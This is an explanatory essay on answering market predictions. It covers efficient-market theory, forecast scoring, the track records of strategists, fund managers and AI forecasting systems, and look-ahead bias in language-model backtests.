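# How AI assistants should answer market and economic predictions

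## What it means for no one to have an edge

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions in ordinary conversation. People ask them about money, and their questions often include a prediction, such as that a crash is coming, a cryptocurrency will rise tenfold, or a recession will start in spring. How an assistant should respond depends partly on how well anyone can forecast prices. The assistant should also state uncertainty honestly, since the person may act on the answer.

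Suppose a user writes, "the market will halve by June, should I sell?" The message combines a forecast, certainty about that forecast, and a request for a decision, which are separate issues. A broad stock index could fall by half even though certainty that it will is unwarranted. Selling may be right for someone who needs the money in July even if the forecast is worthless, and may be wrong for someone who won't touch the money for thirty years even if a fall is more likely than usual. An assistant that goes straight to whether the user should sell takes the forecast for granted.

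The forecast deserves weight only if the user has an edge, meaning a repeatable ability to predict prices more accurately than the current market price does, by enough to cover trading costs. One good call doesn't show an edge, because people often make good calls by luck. Knowing a great deal about companies or the economy isn't an edge either if other traders know the same things and the price already reflects them.

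### Why public news should already be in the price

Suppose anyone who followed the news could see a crash coming by June. They would sell now, and their selling would push the price down until no further fall was foreseeable. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes the same process for good news, in which traders buy on a signal and bid the price up until it fully reflects what the signal implies.

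The economist Paul Samuelson turned this intuition into a theorem in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. His case was the futures contract, an agreement today on a price for goods delivered later. Delcey, in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, sets out the steps. Traders price the contract at the average of the possible prices on the delivery date, weighted by their probabilities, given everything they know today. Tomorrow they will do the same with one more day of news. But today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is simply today's best guess, since traders who expected to revise upward tomorrow would revise upward now. Write Y for the futures price, P for the price at delivery and I for the information available:

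Yₜ = E[P | Iₜ], and so E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[P | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = Yₜ

When no one has an edge, the sequence of prices is what mathematicians call a martingale, meaning the expected next price is the present price. Suppose a bushel of wheat will sell for $4 after a good harvest and $8 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely, so the contract trades at $6. A weather report then changes the odds of a good harvest to either three in four or one in four, and the price moves to $5 or $7. Either move is large, but the two were equally likely beforehand, so nobody could have profited on average by guessing the direction.

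The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that traders use the right probabilities. Samuelson added, in a passage Delcey quotes, that "it does not prove that actual competitive markets work well."

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gives the best-known statement of the idea, calling a market efficient when its prices "fully reflect" available information. Fama noted that nobody can test this definition as it stands, so he compared each return with the return investors should expect for the risk they bear. If r is the return on a share and Φ is a body of information, the excess return is z = r − E(r | Φ), and efficiency requires E(z | Φ) = 0. No trading rule that uses only Φ can then earn more, on average, than a fair return for its risk. In this sense, a market is efficient only with respect to a particular body of information.

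Fama sorted the evidence into weak-form tests of whether past prices help predict returns, semi-strong tests of whether public announcements do, and strong-form tests of whether anyone profits from private information. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the weak and semi-strong tests and limited evidence against it in the strong ones. He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. A user who has read alarming headlines is relying on public information, where the case for efficiency is strong. Even if many sensible people disagree with the current price, Fama argued that disagreement counts against efficiency only if some investors consistently make better evaluations of the available information than those reflected in the price.

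All such tests depend on what counts as a "fair" return. Suppose a researcher finds that shares bought when prices were low relative to dividends went on to earn unusually high returns. The market may have underpriced them, or investors may have demanded higher returns for holding shares in frightening times. The returns would look the same in either case. Two decades later Fama (1991), in a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, called this the joint-hypothesis problem: every test of efficiency also tests a model of what returns ought to be, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. He thought this would probably prevent precise conclusions about how efficient markets are. In his view, the cleanest evidence comes from studies of how prices react to announcements, and it mostly supports efficiency.

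The dispute is still open when it comes to long periods. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), there is no way to predict stock and bond prices over days or weeks, but it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years, because the ratio of prices to dividends tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The Academy gave the prize jointly to Fama, Robert Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, and it did not choose between the two explanations, changing risk and imperfect rationality. The statistics also call for some caution, because Fama reported that one pattern of reversals in three- to five-year returns disappeared once he and Kenneth French left out 1926 to 1940. Even taken at face value, this work gives a reason to expect lower returns over several years from an expensive market, but almost no help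 in predicting that a fall will come in June.

### The risk premium is not an edge

Share prices tend to rise, which is consistent with the claim that their changes are unpredictable. Investors receive a risk premium, the extra average return for holding a risky asset instead of a safe one, and this premium can persist indefinitely in an efficient market. Samuelson extended his theorem from zero expected gain to a constant average percentage gain per period. In *My Life in Finance*, Fama writes that deviations from the return that compensates investors for time and for bearing risk average zero.

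In a made-up example, an index stands at 100, and investors believe it has a 10% chance of being at 50 by June and a 90% chance of being at 108. The average outcome is 102.2, and the expected gain of 2.2 compensates them for waiting and for the risk of a halving. Today's price already reflects that risk, since the shares would cost more without it. If the true chance of a halving were about 14%, the average outcome would drop to 100 and there would be no expected gain. A user who knew that the chance was 20% would therefore know something very valuable, and the user who writes that the crash "will" happen claims to know that it is close to 100%.

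Collecting the premium takes no forecasting skill, since anyone who holds the whole market receives it on average. Someone who doubled their money over a long period in an index fund, which holds all the shares in an index, has shown patience and perhaps good fortune rather than an edge. Someone who sells and waits in cash for a crash gives up the average premium for as long as they wait.

### Why some edges must exist

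If prices already reflected all information, research would earn nothing, so nobody would do it and the information would never get into prices. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this contradiction. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay to learn part of what the risky asset will return; the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay can only partly infer this information from the price, because the asset's supply also varies at random and they cannot tell whether the price rose because of good news or scarce supply.

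Each additional trader who pays for information makes the price more informative and leaves less for the others to gain. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both leave them equally well off. Without random supply, no such equilibrium exists if the information is cheap enough to be worth buying. The price reveals everything the payers know, so each would do better to stop paying, but once they have all stopped, it is worth someone's while to start again. Grossman and Stiglitz called the outcome with random supply "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Fama came to accept the point, writing in 1991 that the extreme version of efficiency is "surely false". He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned.

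In the model, informed traders beat uninformed ones before paying for their information, but they are no better off after paying, because their gains only compensate them for the research. By definition, an edge must leave a trader with a gain after costs, so a trader would presumably need better or cheaper information than competitors can buy. This inference goes beyond the model, which assumes identical traders. A headline is free to everybody, and an answer that an assistant would give to anyone who asked is nearly free, so neither is likely to provide an edge.

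A separate argument supports a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how well prices reflect information. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) defines a passive investor as one who holds every security in a market in proportion to its value, and an active investor as everybody else. Suppose the market returns 8% and passive investors hold 40% of it. They earn 8% before costs, so the investors who hold the other 60% must also average 8%. If active investing costs 1% a year and passive investing 0.1%, the average active dollar earns 7% after costs and the average passive dollar 7.9%. Sharpe noted that some active managers can still beat passive investors after costs, at the expense of other active investors, provided that they manage a minority of the active money.

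Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the sum holds only if the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop members, so passive investors have to trade too, often at worse prices than active investors get. He cites an estimate that changes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost investors who track it at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. Active investors as a group can therefore do slightly better than passive ones before fees. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment management firm, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but the logic seems right, and he still considers low-cost index funds extremely useful for individuals. The gains he measures go largely to firms that buy into new share offerings or trade around index changes, and do little for a private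 person with an opinion about where the market will be in June.

### What the phrase does and does not claim

Taken literally, "no one has an edge" is false. Fama concluded from the studies available in 1991 that corporate insiders have private information that prices do not fully reflect. Pedersen cites one study in which institutional managers beat their benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees. Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* acknowledges that "some few traders do beat" the market. Under the theory, such edges should be small, because competitors trade them away, and expensive to find. They should also be private, because if a firm published a working signal, other traders would act on it until the price reflected it. The forecasts that reach the public free are therefore unlikely to be the valuable ones.

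When a question concerns a traded price and the evidence is public, an assistant should presume that neither its own forecast nor the user's is more accurate than the one implied by the price. A long series of dated forecasts can overturn this presumption if they beat what prices implied at the time, net of costs. Anyone selling an AI system as a market-beater should have to meet the same standard. A few correct calls are not enough, because if a thousand people guess the market's direction five times by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will be right every time and could present that record as skill.

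The presumption that no one has an edge applies to the assistant as much as to the user. An assistant that confidently says the market will not halve by June is also making a forecast, and it makes the same mistake as a user who confidently says it will. Market efficiency doesn't rule out crashes or guarantee that today's price will look sensible in ten years. The Institutional Investor essay holds that there are "no easy pickings left on the table" among individual securities, while whole indexes drift well above or below a reasonable trend for long stretches. A market may therefore be too high without anyone being able to say when that will change.

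### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster with no edge can still forecast well or badly, and the difference is measurable. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they put at 70% occur. The equivalent for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A forecaster's 80% ranges should contain 80% of outcomes, and if they contain 99%, they are too wide. Neither calibration nor coverage can be judged from a single answer. Calibration also does not require insight, since someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of an event may be well calibrated without knowing anything special about this year.

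The Brier score combines these concerns in one number. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 68%, and compare three forecasts of it:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.29 |
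| 68% | 0.1024 | 0.4624 | 0.22 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected score for the first row is 0.68 × 0.0025 + 0.32 × 0.9025, or about 0.29. The overconfident forecast does worse than the coin, even though it favors the more likely outcome. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and nobody can remove it. The second is the penalty for misstating the odds, which grows with the square of the error. With a true chance of 68%, any stated chance above 86% scores worse than the coin.

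The penalty is far heavier for unlikely events. If the chance of a halving by June were really 5%, a forecast of 95% would have an expected score of about 0.86, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of 5%. But the 68% case is probably more instructive, because someone who says 95% there will see the event happen about two times in three and may well remember this as a good record.

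## The record of professional market forecasters

People who ask an AI assistant about a coming crash or boom often got the prediction from a professional, such as a bank strategist or a fund manager. Professionals have research staff, data and pay that depends on results, so if skill at forecasting markets were common, it should show in their records. Economists have checked those records since the 1920s.

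### The first scorecards

Alfred Cowles, an American economist, began collecting published forecasts at the end of 1927, less than two years before the Wall Street crash. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, Cowles (1933) reported that about 7,500 share recommendations from sixteen financial services did on average 1.43% a year worse than the average share. Twenty fire insurance companies picked shares for their own portfolios and trailed by 1.20% a year. Another 24 publications forecast the market as a whole, and an investor who followed them would have done 4% a year worse than the average of random forecasts. Cowles found that the best records were little better than chance would produce.

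One of Alfred Cowles's tests covered William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal. Hamilton announced 90 changes in the market's outlook between 1904 and 1929, and 45 of them were right. Following him would have earned less than holding shares. But Cowles compared the returns without adjusting for risk, as Dimand and Veloce explain in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*. Hamilton's followers would have spent part of those years out of the market, and an investor who bears less risk should expect to earn less.

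Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of the forecasters for up to fifteen and a half years. Two readers graded how bullish each forecast was, and Cowles turned the grade into a share of money to invest: all of it for a wholly bullish forecast, half for a doubtful one and none for a wholly bearish one. On average, following the forecasts beat always keeping half the money in shares by 0.2% a year. The best forecaster was ahead by 6.02% a year and the worst was behind by 5.62%, and a spread this symmetrical looks much like luck.

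The forecasters were also persistently optimistic. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, although the market was falling for more than half of the period and prices ended a third lower than they started. As a group, they were right in every rising market and wrong in every falling one.

Cowles did find one exception, the most successful of the 11. He traced its record back to 1903 and found that its advice would have earned 14.2% a year over 40 years, compared with 10.9% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones industrial average. He had picked this agency for its results after 1928, but its results in the first 25 years did not affect that choice, so they are fairly good evidence of skill. The agency waited for the market to turn and then followed the trend. Cowles thought this might work because, in a century of monthly prices, the market had moved in the same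 direction as the month before about 62% of the time. Some of that pattern came from the way the prices were averaged. The statistician Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging prices within each month, as such series often did, creates such runs even when the underlying prices move at random.

### Year-end targets

The forecasts users are most likely to quote today are year-end targets, which are bank strategists' predictions of where a stock index will close the year. According to columnist Jonathan Levin's yearly scorecard for the S&P 500, carried by Advisor Perspectives, the average target missed by at least 10% in each of the eight years before 2025.

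The strategists did better in 2025, when their average target was 6,614 and the index closed about 3.5% higher, at about 6,845. Levin attributed this to luck, and a rough calculation supports him. If yearly returns vary around their average with a standard deviation of 16%, a reasonable figure for large American shares, someone who forecast the average return every year would miss by about 13 percentage points in a typical year and land within 3.5 points about one year in six. By this measure, the strategists shouldn't be faulted for their large misses, since the market moves too much for anyone without an edge to do better. But their record doesn't support treating a target as information about where the index will be.

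For 2026, the targets in Bloomberg's main survey ranged from 7,000 to 8,100, and all of them implied a rise. Bloomberg Law's *Bullish Equity Analyst Consensus Is a Worry for Some Investors* (2025) reported that they were more tightly clustered than at any time in almost a decade. On average, they implied a gain of 11%, to roughly 7,600. The index climbed to 7,818 on October 6, 2026, but by December 4 it had fallen to around 7,300, within the range of targets and about 4% below their average, with a few weeks of the year left.

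Peter Berezin of BCA Research, the prominent bear of that season, has done worse so far. The survey did not include him. He set a target of 5,280, 28% below the December level, and had wrongly expected a recession in 2025. John Stoltzfus of Oppenheimer, the strategist with the highest target, had been correctly bullish for three years running, but his target for 2022 was 39% too high. A user could have found a "proven" forecaster for either view by choosing which years to look at.

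The targets for 2027 are even more optimistic. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) lists targets from 7,800 to 9,000, which imply returns of 6.9% to 23.3% from the December 4 close. *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (Reuters, 2026) gives an average target of about 8,591 across 11 brokerages, 17% above the index at the time. The strategists cite expected earnings growth of about 16% and share prices that have fallen relative to earnings. Both are public, so other investors have presumably already taken them into account.

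### Why targets cluster and lean upward

Part of the explanation does not reflect badly on the strategists. Shares earn a risk premium, so the best guess for next year is nearly always a rise, even though the market falls in roughly one calendar year in four. Honest guesses should also vary much less than outcomes do. If 20 people each estimate the average roll of a fair die, they should all write 3.5, even though the next roll could be anything from 1 to 6. The gap between the highest and lowest targets therefore measures how much strategists disagree and is a poor guide to how far the market might move.

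Career concerns probably explain some of the rest. Levin observes that a strategist who stays with the consensus can take credit when it is right and point to everyone else when it is wrong, while one who departs from it risks being fired. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) model this in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, employers cannot observe ability directly, but they know that able people tend to receive similar information and so reach similar conclusions. Someone who is wrong therefore looks less able if others did not make the same mistake, and copying others can protect a person's reputation even when it goes against their own evidence. When strategists do this, 20 similar targets provide much less information than 20 independent opinions would.

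Cowles suggested in 1944 that readers prefer good news and that a gloomy forecaster might not stay in business. Banks and brokers also earn money when clients invest. A forecaster without these motives would usually be bullish too, but the motives could explain why an average forecast of 17% is higher than the 14.8% a year that the index returned, including dividends, over the very good decade to 2025.

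### Ranges that are too narrow

A single target doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A long-running survey based at Duke University asked finance chiefs of American companies for a best guess of the S&P 500's return over the next year, along with a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analyzed more than 13,300 answers collected over ten years and found that these 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

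The ranges would have needed to be nearly three times as wide, assuming returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centered correctly. The exact coverage is less certain than 13,300 answers might suggest, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the decade studied, which included the 2008 crash, contains only about ten separate years. But the shortfall is very large, and the ranges did worst in the most uncertain periods.

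Finance chiefs learned a little from experience. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David, Graham and colleagues (2020) tracked those who answered repeatedly, using 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. Their best guesses were about right on average. After a return fell outside someone's range, that person's next range was considerably wider, but still too narrow. Finance chiefs do not forecast markets for a living, so strategists might do better if asked for ranges. But finance chiefs are numerate and deal with financial risk at work, so an assistant should not assume that a confident user judges the odds better.

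### Formulas that predict the past

Perhaps people forecast badly because of careers and overconfidence, and a statistical rule would do better. Economists have proposed many such rules, using dividends, company earnings, interest rates, inflation and other figures. Goyal and Welch (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested them in the way an investor would have had to use them. At each date they fitted the rule only to data available by then, predicted the next period's return above the safe rate, and moved forward. They compared its errors with those of a very simple rival, the average return up to that date. A common way to express the comparison is

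R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the rule) / (mean squared error of the past average)

The result is above zero only if the rule beats the average. Goyal and Welch found that most of the rules had predicted poorly for thirty years and would not have helped an investor time the market. Many had looked good when researchers fitted them to the whole history at once, because the fitting used returns that investors could not have known at the time.

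The main reply was *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), which restricted the rules to economically sensible forecasts, for instance by never letting a rule predict that shares would earn less than the safe rate. Many rules then beat the past average. The improvement was tiny compared with the market's movements, although it could be worth having for an investor who adjusted a portfolio every month. An advantage that small could not justify telling someone that a crash is coming.

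Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, with 29 newer predictors from 26 papers and data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new predictors no longer showed a reliable relationship with returns even over the full history. Of those that did, half failed when tested on data they had not been fitted to. A handful still performed reasonably well, so the evidence does not rule out prediction altogether. But a user who cites one indicator that "has called every crash" has probably found a rule that fits the past, and most such rules that professional economists published did not last.

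### Fund managers

Fund managers do not usually publish forecasts, but they act on them whenever they hold more or less of a share than the market does. Since 2002, the SPIVA scorecard from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculates the S&P 500, has counted how many active funds beat an index. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of large-company American funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79% in 2025. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, notes that there were only three years out of 25 in which most such funds beat the index.

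The table adds full-year results from InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) and ten-year results from Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard*. Each figure is the proportion of funds that trailed their index after fees.

| Type of fund | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Ten years to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US large companies | 79% | 67% | 86% |
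| US medium-sized companies | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| US small companies | 41% | 69% | 76% |
| International shares | 63% | 49% | 90% |
| Global shares | 76% | 53% | 93% |
| Investment-grade bonds, general | 82% | 42% | 78% |
| High-yield bonds | 76% | 49% | 87% |

Most funds in some categories beat their index in 2026. Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed, as did only 35% of funds that buy small companies outside the United States. This could reflect skill, but the results for American shares suggest it could instead depend on which size of company did best. In 2025 large companies did best, and most small-company funds beat their index, perhaps because many also owned some larger companies. In early 2026 small companies did best, and most small-company funds trailed their index. The managers' skill is unlikely to have changed that much in six months. The scorecard offers a similar explanation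 for the international small-company funds, whose index rose only 6% while larger companies did better.

The percentage of funds that trail their benchmarks is higher over ten years almost everywhere, partly because fees accumulate and partly because S&P counts any fund that closes or merges as having trailed. In *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, Swedroe, an investment writer who favors index funds, reports that 95% of American stock funds trailed their benchmarks over 20 years and only 47% survived the period.

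Fees don't fully explain the shortfall, since 78% of large-company funds trailed the index over ten years even before fees. Sharpe's arithmetic implies that the average actively managed dollar should match the market before costs, but funds are only some of the active investors, and a count of funds gives small and large ones equal weight. Large-company accounts that managers run for institutions such as pension funds also lagged when weighted by size, earning 13.9% a year before fees against 14.8% for the index, even though managers choose whether to report these results.

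S&P has an interest in the outcome because it earns licensing fees from index funds. The research firm Morningstar compares active funds with real index funds instead. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that Morningstar found 25% of active funds survived and beat those index funds over ten years. The share was 45% for bond funds and 5% for funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies. Cheaper funds succeeded more often, with 33% of the cheapest fifth succeeding compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

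### The case that the scorecard is too harsh

Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argued in May 2026 that S&P's SPIVA scorecard understates what active funds achieve. Their method, summarized in the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026), credits a closed fund with its returns up to the day it closed, weights funds by the money in them, and compares them with index funds that people can buy. By this method, 43% of the money in active American stock funds came out ahead over the five years to 2024, while S&P had counted 15% of funds. Over 20 years, 55% of the money trailed, compared with 92% of funds on S&P's count, according to Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*. For bonds over ten years, the majority that trailed on S&P's count (71%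 of funds) became a minority (37% of the money).

The association's council of active managers funded the study. Powell, its sharpest critic, also has an interest in the outcome because he works for a firm that sells index portfolios. He accepts the comparison with real index funds but objects to weighting by money. Large funds charge less, he argues, so the results partly reflect investors' choice of cheap funds. He also says that crediting closed funds brings back the bias S&P set out to remove, but this goes too far because the returns of closed funds stay in the calculation. In The Daily Upside's *Have We Been Looking at Active Performance All Wrong?*, Riley reasonably argues that a fund with 19 great years helped its investors even if it then closed.

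Savers may care most about how the typical invested dollar did, and for them the new figures, which weight funds by size, are an improvement. Counting each fund equally makes more sense for judging whether professionals can outguess prices, because a fund with a thousand times the money doesn't have a thousand times as many forecasters. Even by the more generous size-weighted count, most of the money in share funds trailed the index. The bond results are a better argument for active managers, although a bond fund can also beat its index by holding riskier bonds and collecting the premium for them.

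### Whether winners repeat

If some managers have an edge, this year's winners should be more likely than others to win next year. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues tracked the 334 large-company funds that were in the top half for 2021. Fifteen of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years, compared with the 21 or so (6.25%) expected by chance. A gap of six funds could easily be chance, so the result shows an absence of lasting success but doesn't show that winners tend to do worse afterwards.

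Results over a shorter period looked quite different. Of the funds in the top half for 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. This might reflect skill, but other results in the same scorecard give reason for doubt. Among large-company funds, 49% of those in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022 rose to the top quarter for 2023 to 2025, while only 6% of those already at the top stayed there. This reversal probably happened because one style of investing fell out of favor in 2022 and then did well for three years, not because managers' abilities changed. High-yield bond funds look more promising, since 47% of the top quarter over five years were again in the top quarter over the next five, though that 47% is just 18 funds.

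### How long skill takes to show

Short records say little because luck is large compared with any plausible skill. Suppose a manager has a true alpha, meaning return above what the portfolio's risks would explain, of 2% a year. The manager's results also differ from the benchmark's for reasons unrelated to skill, and the standard deviation of that yearly difference is the tracking error, here 6%. Statisticians divide the average gain by its margin of error to get a t-statistic, and usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. Over T years,

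t ≈ (alpha / tracking error) × √T

With these numbers, t = (2/6) × √T, which reaches 2 after 36 years, most of a career. Even then, the manager has only about an even chance of passing, because luck may push the actual record above or below the true alpha. If the alpha were 1%, t would take 144 years to reach 2.

Persistence tests that require a manager to beat the benchmark every year will miss most managers with real but modest skill. The manager in this calculation would beat it in about 63% of years, and so would do it five years in a row only about 10% of the time. The fund data therefore cannot prove that no manager has skill, but they do show that a user or an assistant has little hope of identifying a skilled one from a few years of results.

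Luck produces impressive records among fund managers, just as it does among people tossing coins. *Passive versus Active Fund Performance*, by Crane and Crotty, compares active funds with index funds, whose managers do not try to pick winning shares. An index fund that did better than 95% of its peers had an apparent alpha of 0.42% a month before fees, compared with 0.48% for the active fund at the same rank. Most of the apparent skill at the top of the active rankings therefore also appears among index funds.

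A few records are too good for this explanation. The best known belongs to Medallion, a fund run by the trading firm Renaissance Technologies. Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, calculated that it returned 63.3% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, and that exposure to market risk could not explain these returns. The edge is real, but it is of no use to someone asking an assistant what the market will do, because Renaissance keeps its methods secret and long ago closed the fund to outside investors.

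Medallion's advantage on any one trade was small. Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, quotes the Renaissance executive Robert Mercer as putting the firm's success rate at 50.75%. If trades were independent and equally large, it would take nearly 18,000 to distinguish that rate from a coin toss. A fast trading firm can make that many in days, whereas a strategist publishes one year-end target annually.

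## Whether AI forecasters now have an edge

The Medallion fund's profits mean that "no one can predict this" was never strictly true, and AI may be making it less true. AI systems now compete with people in public forecasting tournaments, and some of their makers report large trading profits. But an AI that forecasts as well as the best people may still lack an edge, because the market price may be more accurate than both.

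### Matching the best human forecasters

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates the other half, the dataset questions, from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The AI systems are compared with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

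The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from these superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

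Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, while the 2024 group worked largely alone. Comparing that group's old answers with those of new AI systems also requires statistical extrapolation, which the institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require little more than a database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but its objections are reasonable. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

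Live tournaments ask about events that haven't happened yet, so bots can't have seen the answers. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave the same 99 questions to professional forecasters and bots, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier the gap had been nearly 18 points. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. But FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting systems, lists a bot called laertes in first place in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, ahead of every human. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that tournament at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The best AI systems and the best people now seem to be about equally good at such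 questions.

### Beating the price

Matching superforecasters matters to an investor only if superforecasters beat the market price. ForecastBench can test this because its entrants see a market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts on market questions whose answers were known by August 11, 2026.

ForecastBench scores these forecasts by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the price implied a 60% chance, a forecaster said 70%, and the event happened, the forecaster's squared error would be 0.09 and the market's 0.16, for a score of −0.07. A negative average means the forecaster was more accurate than the market, and copying the price exactly scores zero. Dominus calculated the average for each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved questions, then redrew each entrant's questions at random 2,000 times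 to see how much the average depended on which questions came up.

In 527 tests, luck will make some entrants look skilled. Dominus therefore applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it flags. After the correction, 442 entrants were worse than the price and none were better.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their average scores were −0.022 and −0.017, and either would pass an ordinary significance test if tested alone. But 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the price, and if none of them had an edge, about two should still pass that test by luck. Dominus argues that these two deserve the easier test because other people had named them in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, although only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because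 the institute had singled out Cassi's system for ranking so high on what were presumably many of the same questions.

The figure of 442 also needs a qualification, because forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the scoring uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate. Someone who copied the price they saw would therefore tend to score slightly worse than the market. Dominus also calculated the score for copying that price, and 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better. The table shows scores on market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50.

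| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models are the closest to a general assistant answering from memory. They did barely better than answering 50% to every question when they weren't given the price. When they were given it, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself.

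Even if Cassi's small lead is real, it may not carry over to financial markets. Manifold, a source of market questions, has run mainly on play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading, so their forecasts are probably easier to beat than a large company's share price. The Financial Times ran a test closer to financial markets, using the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. This is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, close to the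 perfect score of zero.

### Look-ahead bias

Live records take a long time to build, so researchers often use backtests, in which they give a model old information and compare its forecasts with what happened next. But a language model may have read about those outcomes during training. Testing a model on past events whose outcomes it saw in training is an error called look-ahead bias, and it leads researchers to mistake the model's memory for forecasting skill.

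In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave a language model only the company's name, ticker and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model, trained on text up to December 2023, gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. A backtest that included the headline about the loan would have counted this answer as an excellent forecast, even though the model could give it without the headline.

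Gao and colleagues asked the same kind of question about many companies and dates. The share of answers that named a direction fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training ended. Its forecasts from news headlines also looked better on days it had memorized. A one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of memorization raised the apparent predictive power of a headline forecast by about a third, but this effect disappeared after the training cutoff.

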